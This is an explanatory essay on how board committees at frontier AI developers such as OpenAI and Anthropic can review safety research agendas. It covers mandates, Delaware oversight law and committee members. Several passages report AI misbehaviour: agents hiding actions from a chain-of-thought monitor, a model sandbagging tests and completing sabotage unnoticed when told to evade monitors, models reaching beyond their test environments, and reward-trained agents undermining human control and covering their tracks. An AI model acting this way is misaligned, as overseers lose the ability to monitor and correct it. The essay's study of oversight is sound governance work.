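# How a board committee can evaluate an AI developer's safety research agenda using outside information

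## What the committee is asked to judge

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies also pay researchers to work on safety, which means getting a model to do what its makers intend (called alignment), noticing when it doesn't, and keeping people from misusing it. No company can study every safety problem at once. A company's safety research agenda is the set of problems it has chosen to study, along with the people, computing power and deadlines it gives to each. The company's own researchers and executives make most of these choices. If they choose badly, the company may end up with a very capable model and no reliable way to check it.

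The board of directors could in principle catch such a mistake. It is much less clear that directors can do so in practice, because they don't do the research and depend on others for nearly everything they know about it.

### Boards, committees and management

A board of directors has final authority over a company but does not run it from day to day. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees the rest. The chief executive and the executives below them are the management. Some directors are also managers. An independent director has no job at the company and no other tie to it, such as a large contract or a relative in charge, that would make it awkward to disagree with management.

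Full boards meet too rarely to study any one subject in depth, so they delegate subjects to committees of a few directors, who report back. The most familiar is the audit committee, which oversees the accounts. The chief executive of the bank BNY Mellon chairs OpenAI's, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. An audit committee can compare what managers tell it with settled accounting rules, but safety research has no comparable rules yet.

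OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the best-documented example of a board committee for AI safety. OpenAI (2024) announced it on May 28 of that year, less than ten days after dissolving its Superalignment team (Fortune, 2024). Its first members were four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five of the company's technical and policy leads, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Managers therefore sat on the committee that would advise the board about management's safety decisions. That September, OpenAI made it an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). It gained the authority to delay a model's release, and Altman was no longer a member, Engadget reported. Its membership has changed since then. The committee now belongs to the board of the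 nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, and it covers safety and security practices across OpenAI. The September update mentioned safety evaluations, launches and monitoring after release, but not the choice of research problems, though the committee's current remit could presumably include it.

### How a developer sets its agenda

Part of the agenda consists of stated bets. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explains that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. He concludes that being able to check alignment in practice is arguably even more important than the techniques for producing it. OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking alignment is to read the reasoning that models write down as they work. He also says the company could make its models better at mathematics research but has chosen to prioritize automating AI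 research, including alignment research.

Other choices look administrative. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorted dangerous capabilities into those the company formally tracks and those it is still studying. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new and either instantaneous or irremediable. The study list included sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming on a test), long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards. A risk that nobody can yet measure therefore stays a research topic, and how fast it moves to the tracked list depends on how many people work on it. Team structure matters too. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, OpenAI put its safety department under a vice president for research and safety in July 2026 so that safety staff would have a say earlier in model development.

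OpenAI has said little publicly about its safety research agenda as a whole. Arb Research, in a survey of the field's safety teams, listed OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None". Anthropic publishes more, including a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals with target dates, and revisions to the roadmap show how its agenda changes from month to month. In May 2026 it moved one phase of a project on extreme security from May 15 to September 30 to free staff for a broader effort to harden its systems. On October 19 it retired the roadmap's alignment goal without a replacement, while it spends "more time reflecting" on which alignment goals work best. It left in place a commitment to publish updates to the document that describes how its Claude models should behave.

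These are ordinary management decisions, and some of them are surely right. A committee that reviews the agenda has to judge which ones are right.

### Two questions about one monitor

In an agenda review, the committee judges whether the developer is studying the right safety problems, and whether it is doing so soundly, with enough resources and in time. A committee can easily mistake a controls review, which checks whether safeguards already in place work as intended, for an agenda review.

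OpenAI's primary bet is on monitoring its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A second AI system, the monitor, can read this text and raise a flag if the model seems to be planning something it shouldn't. The controls question is whether this monitor catches what it should, while the agenda question is whether OpenAI should rely on monitoring at all and what it is studying in case monitoring fails.

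METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, worked on the controls question at OpenAI for three weeks in July and August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A board that heard this would have some reason to be more confident in the monitor.

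It would have learned little about the bet. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and extended its monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools, which takes significant computing power. The same announcement, *Safety overview* (2026), reported that Astra was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an overseer is less able to notice misbehaviour from its written reasoning and actions. Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests undetected and sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did. Still, the company concluded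 that it needs ways to audit alignment that go beyond the chain of thought.

Some invented numbers show how both things can be true. Suppose that 95 of every 100 harmful acts leave a trace in the written reasoning, and the monitor catches 98% of those, or about 93. If only half of the next model's harmful acts leave a trace, the same monitor, still catching 98% of those, catches 49 of every 100. A controls review that plants visible misbehaviour and counts the catches would report 98% both times. A better review would also test models that try to hide their misbehaviour, which is how OpenAI found the decline, but it would still only measure the problem, and deciding what to study in response would be a matter for the agenda.

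Fixing the monitor wouldn't help much either, because none of the three causes Pachocki gives for the decline is a fault in the monitor. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and the company has to supervise many of those messages in training, which makes it harder to keep the private reasoning separate. Second, models are getting better at manipulating how they reason. Third, they can do more without writing anything.

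The weakness was foreseeable. In mid-2025 Pachocki and several OpenAI colleagues helped write a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo recalled after Astra's release. A committee reviewing the agenda that summer could have asked what would replace it, and when. Outside experts have since raised a related worry about looped Transformers, a model design that Astra uses. According to Fortune (2026), several were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and extending it until nobody can read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Even a very good test of Astra's monitor would not have brought that proposal to a board's attention.

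OpenAI has research lines (strands of the agenda, each with its own question and team) meant to deal with the problem. Pachocki mentions ways of keeping the reasoning readable, and monitors with direct access to the network's internal workings. He gives no staffing, computing budget or date for any of them, so an outsider can't tell whether the answer to the agenda question is good or bad, though the committee could presumably ask for these details.

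### What reaches the board

The people who wrote the agenda are best placed to answer questions about it, but they may be biased in its favor even if they are honest. Someone who has spent three years on a method knows its strengths better than anybody, but also has reasons to want to believe in it.

Company leaders also have a large say in what the directors see. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board's committee oversees those decisions. Company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations, though OpenAI also promised the committee regular contact with members of the safety and security teams. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal obligations on severe risks, managers similarly propose changes, and the committee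 sees the "material" ones. The company "may" seek the views of outside experts but doesn't have to.

This is a much bigger problem for an agenda review than for a controls review, where somebody can test the safeguards that exist. The most important fact about an agenda may be a line of research that managers considered and dropped, or one that nobody proposed, and neither is likely to appear in a briefing.

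Anthropic's board has more information than most, since it receives the unredacted roadmap. But one item behind the alignment goal that the company retired shows why this may not be enough. According to the update in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company ran a new oversight process over a sample of its training data to look for conflicts with Claude's intended character. The process found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. That decision was sensible if there was nothing more to find, but poor if the process missed conflicts that were there. A director without technical help can't tell which is the case and has to rely on the people who made the decision.

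Directors sometimes come to doubt the briefings they receive. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and in a call afterwards directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception, according to reporting in *The New Yorker* that the commentator thezvi relays in *OpenAI #16*. Altman soon returned. Managers don't always bury bad news, since the evidence of Astra's falling monitorability comes from OpenAI itself. But a board with no other source cannot tell whether a briefing is candid or leaves bad news out.

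### Three answers

One response is that only researchers can judge research, so a board should confine itself to process. The premise has serious support. Anthropic (2026) holds that effective safety research requires "close contact with frontier AI systems". OpenAI funds independent alignment work but argues that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do the part that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. Pachocki calls the field largely an experimental science, in which the results of big training runs sometimes surprise the people running them. OpenAI also says in a recruitment notice for alignment researchers that "priorities shift as models and evidence change". On this view, a director who meets the researchers every few months would be second-guessing a list of priorities that is already out of date, but could usefully ask whether the right people reviewed the agenda,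 whether dissenters got a hearing and whether anyone wrote down the reasons. Neither company explicitly draws this conclusion about boards, though a structure in which experts recommend, executives decide and directors oversee comes close to it.

Others think a committee can judge the substance if it has outside information, meaning evidence or opinion from people whom management does not direct. Directors on an audit committee, for example, compare the managers' account with an auditor's without keeping the books themselves. OpenAI describes outside assessors as a protection "against self-confirmation", and Altman said in November 2026 that an outside opinion on safety work would become increasingly valuable, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's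 committee in September, writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he wants the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that directors could reasonably use too.

How much an outside assessment tells the committee about the research agenda depends heavily on what the assessors examine. On November 16, 2026 OpenAI announced that four embedded assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would have continuing access to its internal systems and staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord of September 2026, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its "safety controls". Much of the work is therefore close to a controls review, but parts of it bear on the agenda. Transluce will look for what is missing from OpenAI's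 alignment evaluations. Apollo will examine, among other claims, whether the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She thinks employees are the people who show assessors what they have missed. OpenAI responds that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

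The remaining view is that regulators or independent bodies should do the job, because a company's own board is the wrong place for it however well informed the directors are. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, was asked whether he is trustworthy. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reported that she said things are in a bad way if hopes for the future rest on one person being trustworthy, and that she argued for different structures with more people involved. Pachocki wants today's voluntary commitments to become mandatory safety bars, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Christiano believes reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination, though he also thinks developers can do a great deal on their own.

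People who want a public authority disagree about how strong it should be. The podcaster Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticises a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic circulated privately. By his account, the government could halt a training run only by persuading a single federal court of an imminent risk, and the order would lapse after 45 days. The power to stop training is also different from a judgement about research. An official who can halt a dangerous run may still have no opinion on whether the developer should have started work on a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring two years earlier. To form one, the official would need much the same help as a director.

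## The committee's duties and powers

A committee needs the authority to ask about a research agenda before it can judge it. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, sets few limits on granting that authority. Under section 141(a) of the state's corporation code, the board directs all of a company's business, including research spending and the timing of product releases. Section 141(c) lets the board delegate nearly all of its authority to a committee, through a resolution or the bylaws. A board could therefore set up a committee at any time to review the safety research agenda, or even to change it. Most of the mandates that companies and governments have written so far are narrower.

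### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about one page long. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The signatories agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes each one.

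The first layer is the controls themselves. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also agrees to ensure that its models don't hack technical systems or access them in unintended ways. The hacking commitment probably reflects recent events. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments.

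Next, an internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same things. Each company also designates an independent committee of its board to oversee the internal and external auditors and the teams that run the controls. The committee receives their reports and must "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

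The internal team, the auditor and the directors therefore all review the company's existing controls. None of the four layers refers to research or requires anyone to judge whether the company is studying the right problems. For example, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor could pass all three reviews even as new models became harder to monitor.

A more generous reading would let the committee ask about research, but only once somebody has found a fault in a control. The controls have to monitor "alignment", and nobody can do that well for next year's models without research. If an auditor reported that a monitor was becoming less able to track what a model does, the only lasting remedy might be a new line of research, and a committee charged with seeing that problems get fixed could reasonably ask about it. This reading wouldn't have helped a committee in mid-2025, when the monitor worked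 and the worry was about its replacement.

The accord also sets no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and the companies are to meet regularly to work out standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. These concerns could matter for research agendas in particular. It would be sensible for six companies to divide up the unsolved safety problems among themselves, but their lawyers might object.

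Since September the signatories have mainly set dates. At a meeting on December 3, they agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce how they would put the controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Each company "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord. Because the accord is about controls, the committee will probably spend its first meeting on them.

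OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee and the four embedded assessors it announced in November. Anthropic has a two-member safety and risk committee, which The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) describes in its coverage of the company's plans to go public.

### What the written mandates allow

To review a safety research agenda, a committee needs access to documents, the ability to hire advisers who don't answer to management, and a way to make management listen, such as the power to delay a release. It also helps if the committee's written duties include reviewing research priorities.

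OpenAI's committee has the clearest power over releases. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public purpose. It first had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published her conditions for not objecting, and OpenAI signed a memorandum with similar commitments in California. Under the Delaware terms, the committee stays with the OpenAI Foundation and can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

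The terms are weaker on information. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings without being a director, and receives the same safety and security information as the directors. That doesn't obviously cover anything management hasn't sent the directors, such as a proposal for a research line that the executives turned down. When OpenAI announced the committee in 2024, it said the company would retain outside experts to support the committee. It is unclear whether the committee can choose and pay its own advisers.

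The terms don't mention research priorities. A committee that can halt a release still has a lot of leverage over them, since it could refuse to approve a model until the company had a better way to check its alignment. But this leverage comes late, when the model exists and the company wants to sell it, and research that needed two years should have started long before then.

Anthropic relies less on a committee's powers than on who picks the directors. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's filing for its share sale. Anthropic says that directors appointed by the Trust now make up a majority of the board. The seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on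 general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

This gives the Trust influence over everything the board does, but little control over any one decision. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. Presumably it can't demand a change to the research agenda either. It could only replace directors with people who would do these things. Zvi Mowshowitz is sceptical even of that. His blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right, the expertise to question a research agenda would have to come from the board or its advisers.

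Anthropic's directors can get more information than the Trust's powers alone would suggest. Besides receiving the unredacted roadmap, they may inspect the company's books and records under section 220(d) of the Delaware code, for a purpose reasonably related to their position as directors. Because the full board directs the business, it can also delay a release or move researchers from one problem to another. It is less clear how much of this authority the two-member safety and risk committee holds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages severe risks, provides for external review. But the provisions on choosing reviewers, giving them access and deciding what they cover are in the section on risk reports, which is separate from the section on the roadmap. Extending this kind of review to the roadmap would be a fairly small change, and would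 apply outside information to the research agenda itself.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to mentioning research resources. The Code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, a developer assigns oversight of severe risks to its board or another suitable independent body, and can give this job to a specific board committee. The board must also oversee whether the people responsible for managing those risks have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

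Computing power and staff make up half of an agenda. But the duty concerns resources for managing risks, so it covers safety researchers only if the company counts them among the people who manage risks. A board could meet this duty by confirming that the safety teams are well funded, without asking what they work on.

| Mandate | Demand documents | Hire its own advisers | Delay a release | Touch research priorities |
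|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Receives reports, with no stated right to more | Oversees the outside auditor, with no stated right to hire others | Not mentioned, though it must see that problems get fixed | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's committee | Chair gets the safety information that company directors get | Unclear | Yes | Only indirectly, through its power over releases |
| Anthropic's board | Yes, by directors' right of inspection | Yes for the full board, unclear for its committee | Yes for the full board, unclear for its committee | Yes for the full board, unclear for its committee |
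| Anthropic's Trust | Unclear | Unclear | Only by changing directors | Only by changing directors |
| EU Code | Board must see that risk staff have the information they need | Outside assurance where appropriate | No separate board veto | Board oversees resources for managing risk |

Published safety frameworks don't fill the gaps. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria in four areas, one of which was governance, including board oversight and audit. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%. The scores reflect what companies have written down, so a board that does more than its framework promises would score too low.

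### What Delaware courts expect of directors

In addition to any duties the company sets, Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports the company's central risks to them. They must also respond to the warnings it produces. Four cases show how much this oversight duty requires.

Directors' duty of oversight began with *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had pleaded guilty to a federal charge over payments to doctors and paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise. The directors knew that the company paid doctors, but lawyers had advised them that the contracts were legal, and the outside auditor had found no material weakness in the company's controls. Chancellor William Allen saw little evidence of bad faith and approved a settlement in which the directors paid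 nothing. He wrote that directors would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, and he called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted his approach in 2006. Since then, a plaintiff has had to show either that directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they set one up and then consciously ignored it.

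*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after listeria in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but according to the complaint these never reached the directors, who had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. Blue Bell argued that it followed food regulations and had inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because those were management's arrangements, and the board had apparently made no effort of its own to monitor a risk that was "mission critical" for a company that only made ice cream.

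Of the four cases, *Clovis Oncology*, decided later that year, comes closest to the oversight of a research agenda. Clovis had no drug on the market, and its prospects depended on a lung cancer treatment in clinical trials. Under the trial's rules, a shrinking tumour counted as a response only if a later scan confirmed it. Managers were publishing a response rate that included unconfirmed cases, and the true rate was about half as high. The complaint described board papers that showed what managers were doing. The Court of Chancery allowed the claim that the directors had ignored these warnings to proceed, partly because many of them were experts who would have understood the rules. So courts will sometimes expect directors to follow technical evidence, at least when there is an accepted standard and board papers show a breach of it.

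The *Boeing* case (2021) followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety (it created one after the second crash) and didn't discuss the subject regularly. According to the complaint, directors treated the first crash largely as a public-relations problem and accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe. The Court of Chancery allowed both the claim that the board had no safety reporting system and the claim that it ignored the first crash as a warning sign.

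*Marchand*, *Clovis* and *Boeing* were rulings on whether a case could proceed, so the judges assumed that the complaints were true. None found a director liable. Many similar claims fail at this stage. In 2022, for example, the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against directors of the software company SolarWinds over a huge cyberattack, even though the full board had allegedly received no cybersecurity report for more than two years. Two committees were responsible for the subject, and the court reasoned that poor oversight by them did not amount to bad faith. The directors also benefited because the complaint didn't show them allowing the company to break the law.

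A weak research agenda seems much closer to SolarWinds than to Blue Bell, because choosing the wrong safety problems is generally legal and reasonable people disagree about which ones are wrong. A board that discussed the agenda once or twice a year, even if it did so badly, would probably be safe from this kind of claim.

### When directors may rely on experts

Section 141(e) of the Delaware code further protects directors who rely in good faith on an outside expert, provided they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. This suits a committee that can't do the research itself. But an assessor who is good at breaking monitors may have no special competence to judge whether monitoring is the right approach, and directors who relied on the assessor's report for that might lose their protection. They would also have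 trouble claiming it if they never really relied on the advice, or if the problem was so obvious that they should have seen it anyway.

The same section also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's own officers and employees. A committee that consults only the head of research gets much the same protection as one that pays for a second opinion, so the law permits directors to seek outside information about the agenda but gives them little reason to do so.

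A US official's claim that an outside auditor's report gives the accord "real legal teeth" has some merit. Once a committee has received a report that a control doesn't work, its members can't claim they didn't know, and if they consciously do nothing, shareholders have the beginnings of a case like *Clovis*. A company that publicly promises audits and then skips them might also face claims that it misled customers or investors.

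But the report could just as easily protect the directors. Price Waterhouse's clean report helped the board in *Caremark*, and section 141(e) lets directors rely on a favourable assessment in much the same way. Merely appointing a committee that meets and receives reports makes it very hard to claim that the board had no reporting system. Breaking the accord is not in itself illegal either. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". The directors therefore face a real risk of liability mainly where an auditor finds a serious fault and they can be shown to have ignored it. They face little such risk over the research agenda, because the auditor isn't asked to look at it.

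The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit and has no shareholders to bring such a suit against its directors, so attorneys general are the more likely enforcers. In November 2026 California filed a suit that names the Foundation. The state's claims are allegations and don't establish what the Foundation's directors knew or whether they failed in any duty.

### A mandate that includes research

If neither the accord nor the courts will push a committee towards the agenda, the board has to put it in the committee's mandate. Six clauses would probably be enough:

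1. At least twice a year, the committee carries out an agenda review, separately from any controls review.
2. Management gives the committee the full agenda, with the people, computing power and deadlines for each research line, and a list of the lines it has dropped or rejected since the last review, with reasons.
3. The committee may demand any document and speak to any researcher without a manager present.
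4. The committee has its own budget, and hires and dismisses its own outside advisers. They report to it directly, and it records why it considers each of them competent on the question it has asked.
5. Management answers the committee's findings in writing by a fixed date, either accepting each one or explaining why not.
6. The committee may make the training or release of a model conditional on a stated research result. Otherwise, management keeps control of research priorities.

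The first two clauses matter most, because without them the committee may never learn that there is anything to ask about. The list of rejected lines of research takes little effort to produce and is hard for an outsider to reconstruct. Recording why an adviser is competent takes a few minutes and helps directors meet the conditions of section 141(e).

Researchers are most likely to object to the last clause. They could say that directors will set conditions based on last year's understanding of the problem, and that a team working to satisfy the board will neglect something more important. This is a fair worry, so the clause covers a result and leaves the method to the researchers. A board that still thinks the clause goes too far could drop it and keep the other five, but management could then more easily give polite answers and change nothing.

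Company lawyers may also object that a committee with more information has more warnings to ignore, and so more ways to get sued. That is true in principle, but the directors of Blue Bell got into trouble because they had no information. A committee that hears a warning, takes advice and writes down its reasons is in a strong position even if it turns out to be wrong. The signatories that still have to set up a committee before the end of January will need a board resolution to do so, and could include these clauses in it.

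## Who should sit on the committee

A committee with all six clauses in its mandate still needs members who know what to ask. The natural candidates have done alignment research, but most of them have worked for a developer, taken its money or trained with the researchers whose choices they would be judging. Most people without such ties can't judge the research. An audit committee rarely has this problem, because many people who have never worked for the company can read its accounts.

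### Why the experts have ties

A few companies control the access researchers need to study the most capable models. Many people therefore learn the work at one of those companies and later move to another, or to a body that checks them. OpenAI's head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, came from Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). John Schulman, who sat on OpenAI's first safety committee, left for Anthropic in August 2024 (The Bradford Era, *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety*, 2024). Geoffrey Irving has worked at OpenAI and has been chief scientist of the UK government institute that tests AI models (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*).

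Experts who have never worked for the same employer may still hold the same view. The 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but fragile had authors from OpenAI, METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the UK institute. They may well be right, but if a committee asked one of them for a second opinion on OpenAI's primary bet, it would be asking a co-author of Pachocki, who defends that bet.

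The usual tests of independence miss most of what could bias a member's judgment of the research. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, for example, a director doesn't count as independent if they worked for the company in the past three years, or if their current employer does a lot of business with it. These rules don't exclude a researcher who left five years ago and still believes in the method she helped invent, or one who hopes the company will hire him next year.

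### OpenAI's five members

OpenAI's committee, for example, had four members in September 2024: Zico Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman (Fortune, 2024). Paul Christiano joined two years later, so the committee has five members if nobody has left.

Kolter, the chair, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon. He works mainly on robustness, meaning whether a model keeps behaving properly when someone tries to make it fail. In 2023, his team found ways to automatically generate text that gets past a language model's safeguards, according to OpenAI (2024). This work prepares him very well for a controls review. It helps less directly with deciding whether OpenAI should move researchers from chain-of-thought monitoring to something else, though he is far better placed to decide that than a lawyer or a general.

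Kolter's most important outside tie is to Gray Swan, an AI security company that he says he co-founded and serves as chief technical adviser. He also advises the engineering company Bosch. In March 2026 Gray Swan released the results of a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 models. It designed the competition with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). The research paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists Kolter, three OpenAI employees and three Anthropic employees among its authors.

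Such a collaboration is not improper, and it probably makes Kolter a better judge of OpenAI's defences. It also gives his company a reason to stay on good terms with the managers he may have to overrule. The conflict would be more serious if OpenAI were a large paying customer. Kolter might also overrate research on the kind of attack that Gray Swan specialises in. The obvious remedy is for him to tell the committee about any payments and leave the room when it discusses work that Gray Swan does or wants to do.

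Christiano's background is closer to the research agenda. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit where METR, now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, began as a team. If Christiano and METR agree about something, the committee should bear in mind that both may have formed their views there.

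He also remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates frontier models. He recuses himself there from anything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This protects the government's work from his role at OpenAI, but CAISI loses an experienced evaluator for every company's models. The recusal also doesn't settle how he should handle, at OpenAI, any confidential information he has learned about its rivals. CAISI has its own link to the chair, because its parent agency, NIST, says it worked with Gray Swan on the hijacking competition.

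Despite these ties, Christiano wrote in his first public statement as a director that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that the numbers were subjective. He also warned that training agents to get as much reward as possible, which is related to the method he helped develop, could motivate them to undermine human control and cover their tracks. A former employee can evidently criticise both the company and his own field. But this is easier on a director's first day than after two years of working with the same people, and it is easier to give a general warning than to tell a particular team that its project should end.

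The other three members have fewer ties to the research. D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora and was once Facebook's chief technology officer. He has shown he will act against management. He was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, and the only one of them to stay on the board (Fortune, 2024). But Quora runs Poe, a chat service that offers OpenAI's models along with others. In *A timeline of the OpenAI board*, the commentator Loeber counted this as a significant conflict of interest at the time of the dismissal. Poe gives D'Angelo a commercial interest in what OpenAI releases, and perhaps a smaller one in what it studies.

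Nakasone is a retired general who led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. Seligman is a lawyer who handled the aftermath of the 2014 hack of Sony's film studio as the company's general counsel, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). They should be good at judging security and how organisations behave in a crisis, but neither has a research background that would help much in choosing between two approaches to alignment.

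OpenAI calls its non-executive directors independent. But under the arrangements in OpenAI's *Our structure*, every Foundation director except Kolter also joined the commercial company's board, and a second director was to leave that board by October 2026. Christiano is only a non-voting observer on it, and OpenAI may have kept that promise by appointing him. If so, Kolter and Christiano, the two committee members who can judge research, are the most separate from the commercial board but the least separate from the people who do the research. The other three members are generally closer to the commercial board and further from the researchers.

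Having two AI researchers on the board is much better than having one. When Kolter joined in 2024, he was the only one, and the other directors had no colleague who could tell them if he was wrong. He and Christiano come from different parts of the field, so they can at least disagree usefully.

### What research on boards has found

Economists have studied how outside and expert directors affect ordinary companies. Their results suggest what to worry about when choosing a safety committee, but they don't settle who should sit on it.

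It is hard to measure whether outside directors help, because companies choose their own boards. A struggling company might appoint outsiders to reassure investors, and the outsiders would then seem to have caused the trouble. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas, 2010) addresses this problem by studying a legal change that forced some companies to add outsiders. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the stock-exchange rules that followed it required listed American companies to have fully independent audit committees. Some already did, while others had to add outside directors. The economists compared how the two groups' boards and performance changed between 2000 and 2005, measuring performance by profits, market value and share returns.

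Adding outsiders improved performance at companies that were easy to learn about and worsened it at companies that were hard to learn about. Duchin and his colleagues judged this difficulty by how many financial analysts followed each company, how much the analysts' forecasts disagreed and how wrong the forecasts turned out to be.

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira's *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) offers one explanation, using a mathematical model and no company data. In the model, a board both advises and monitors the chief executive. The chief executive, who values control, gets better advice by telling the board more, but a well-informed board is also more likely to overrule the chief executive.

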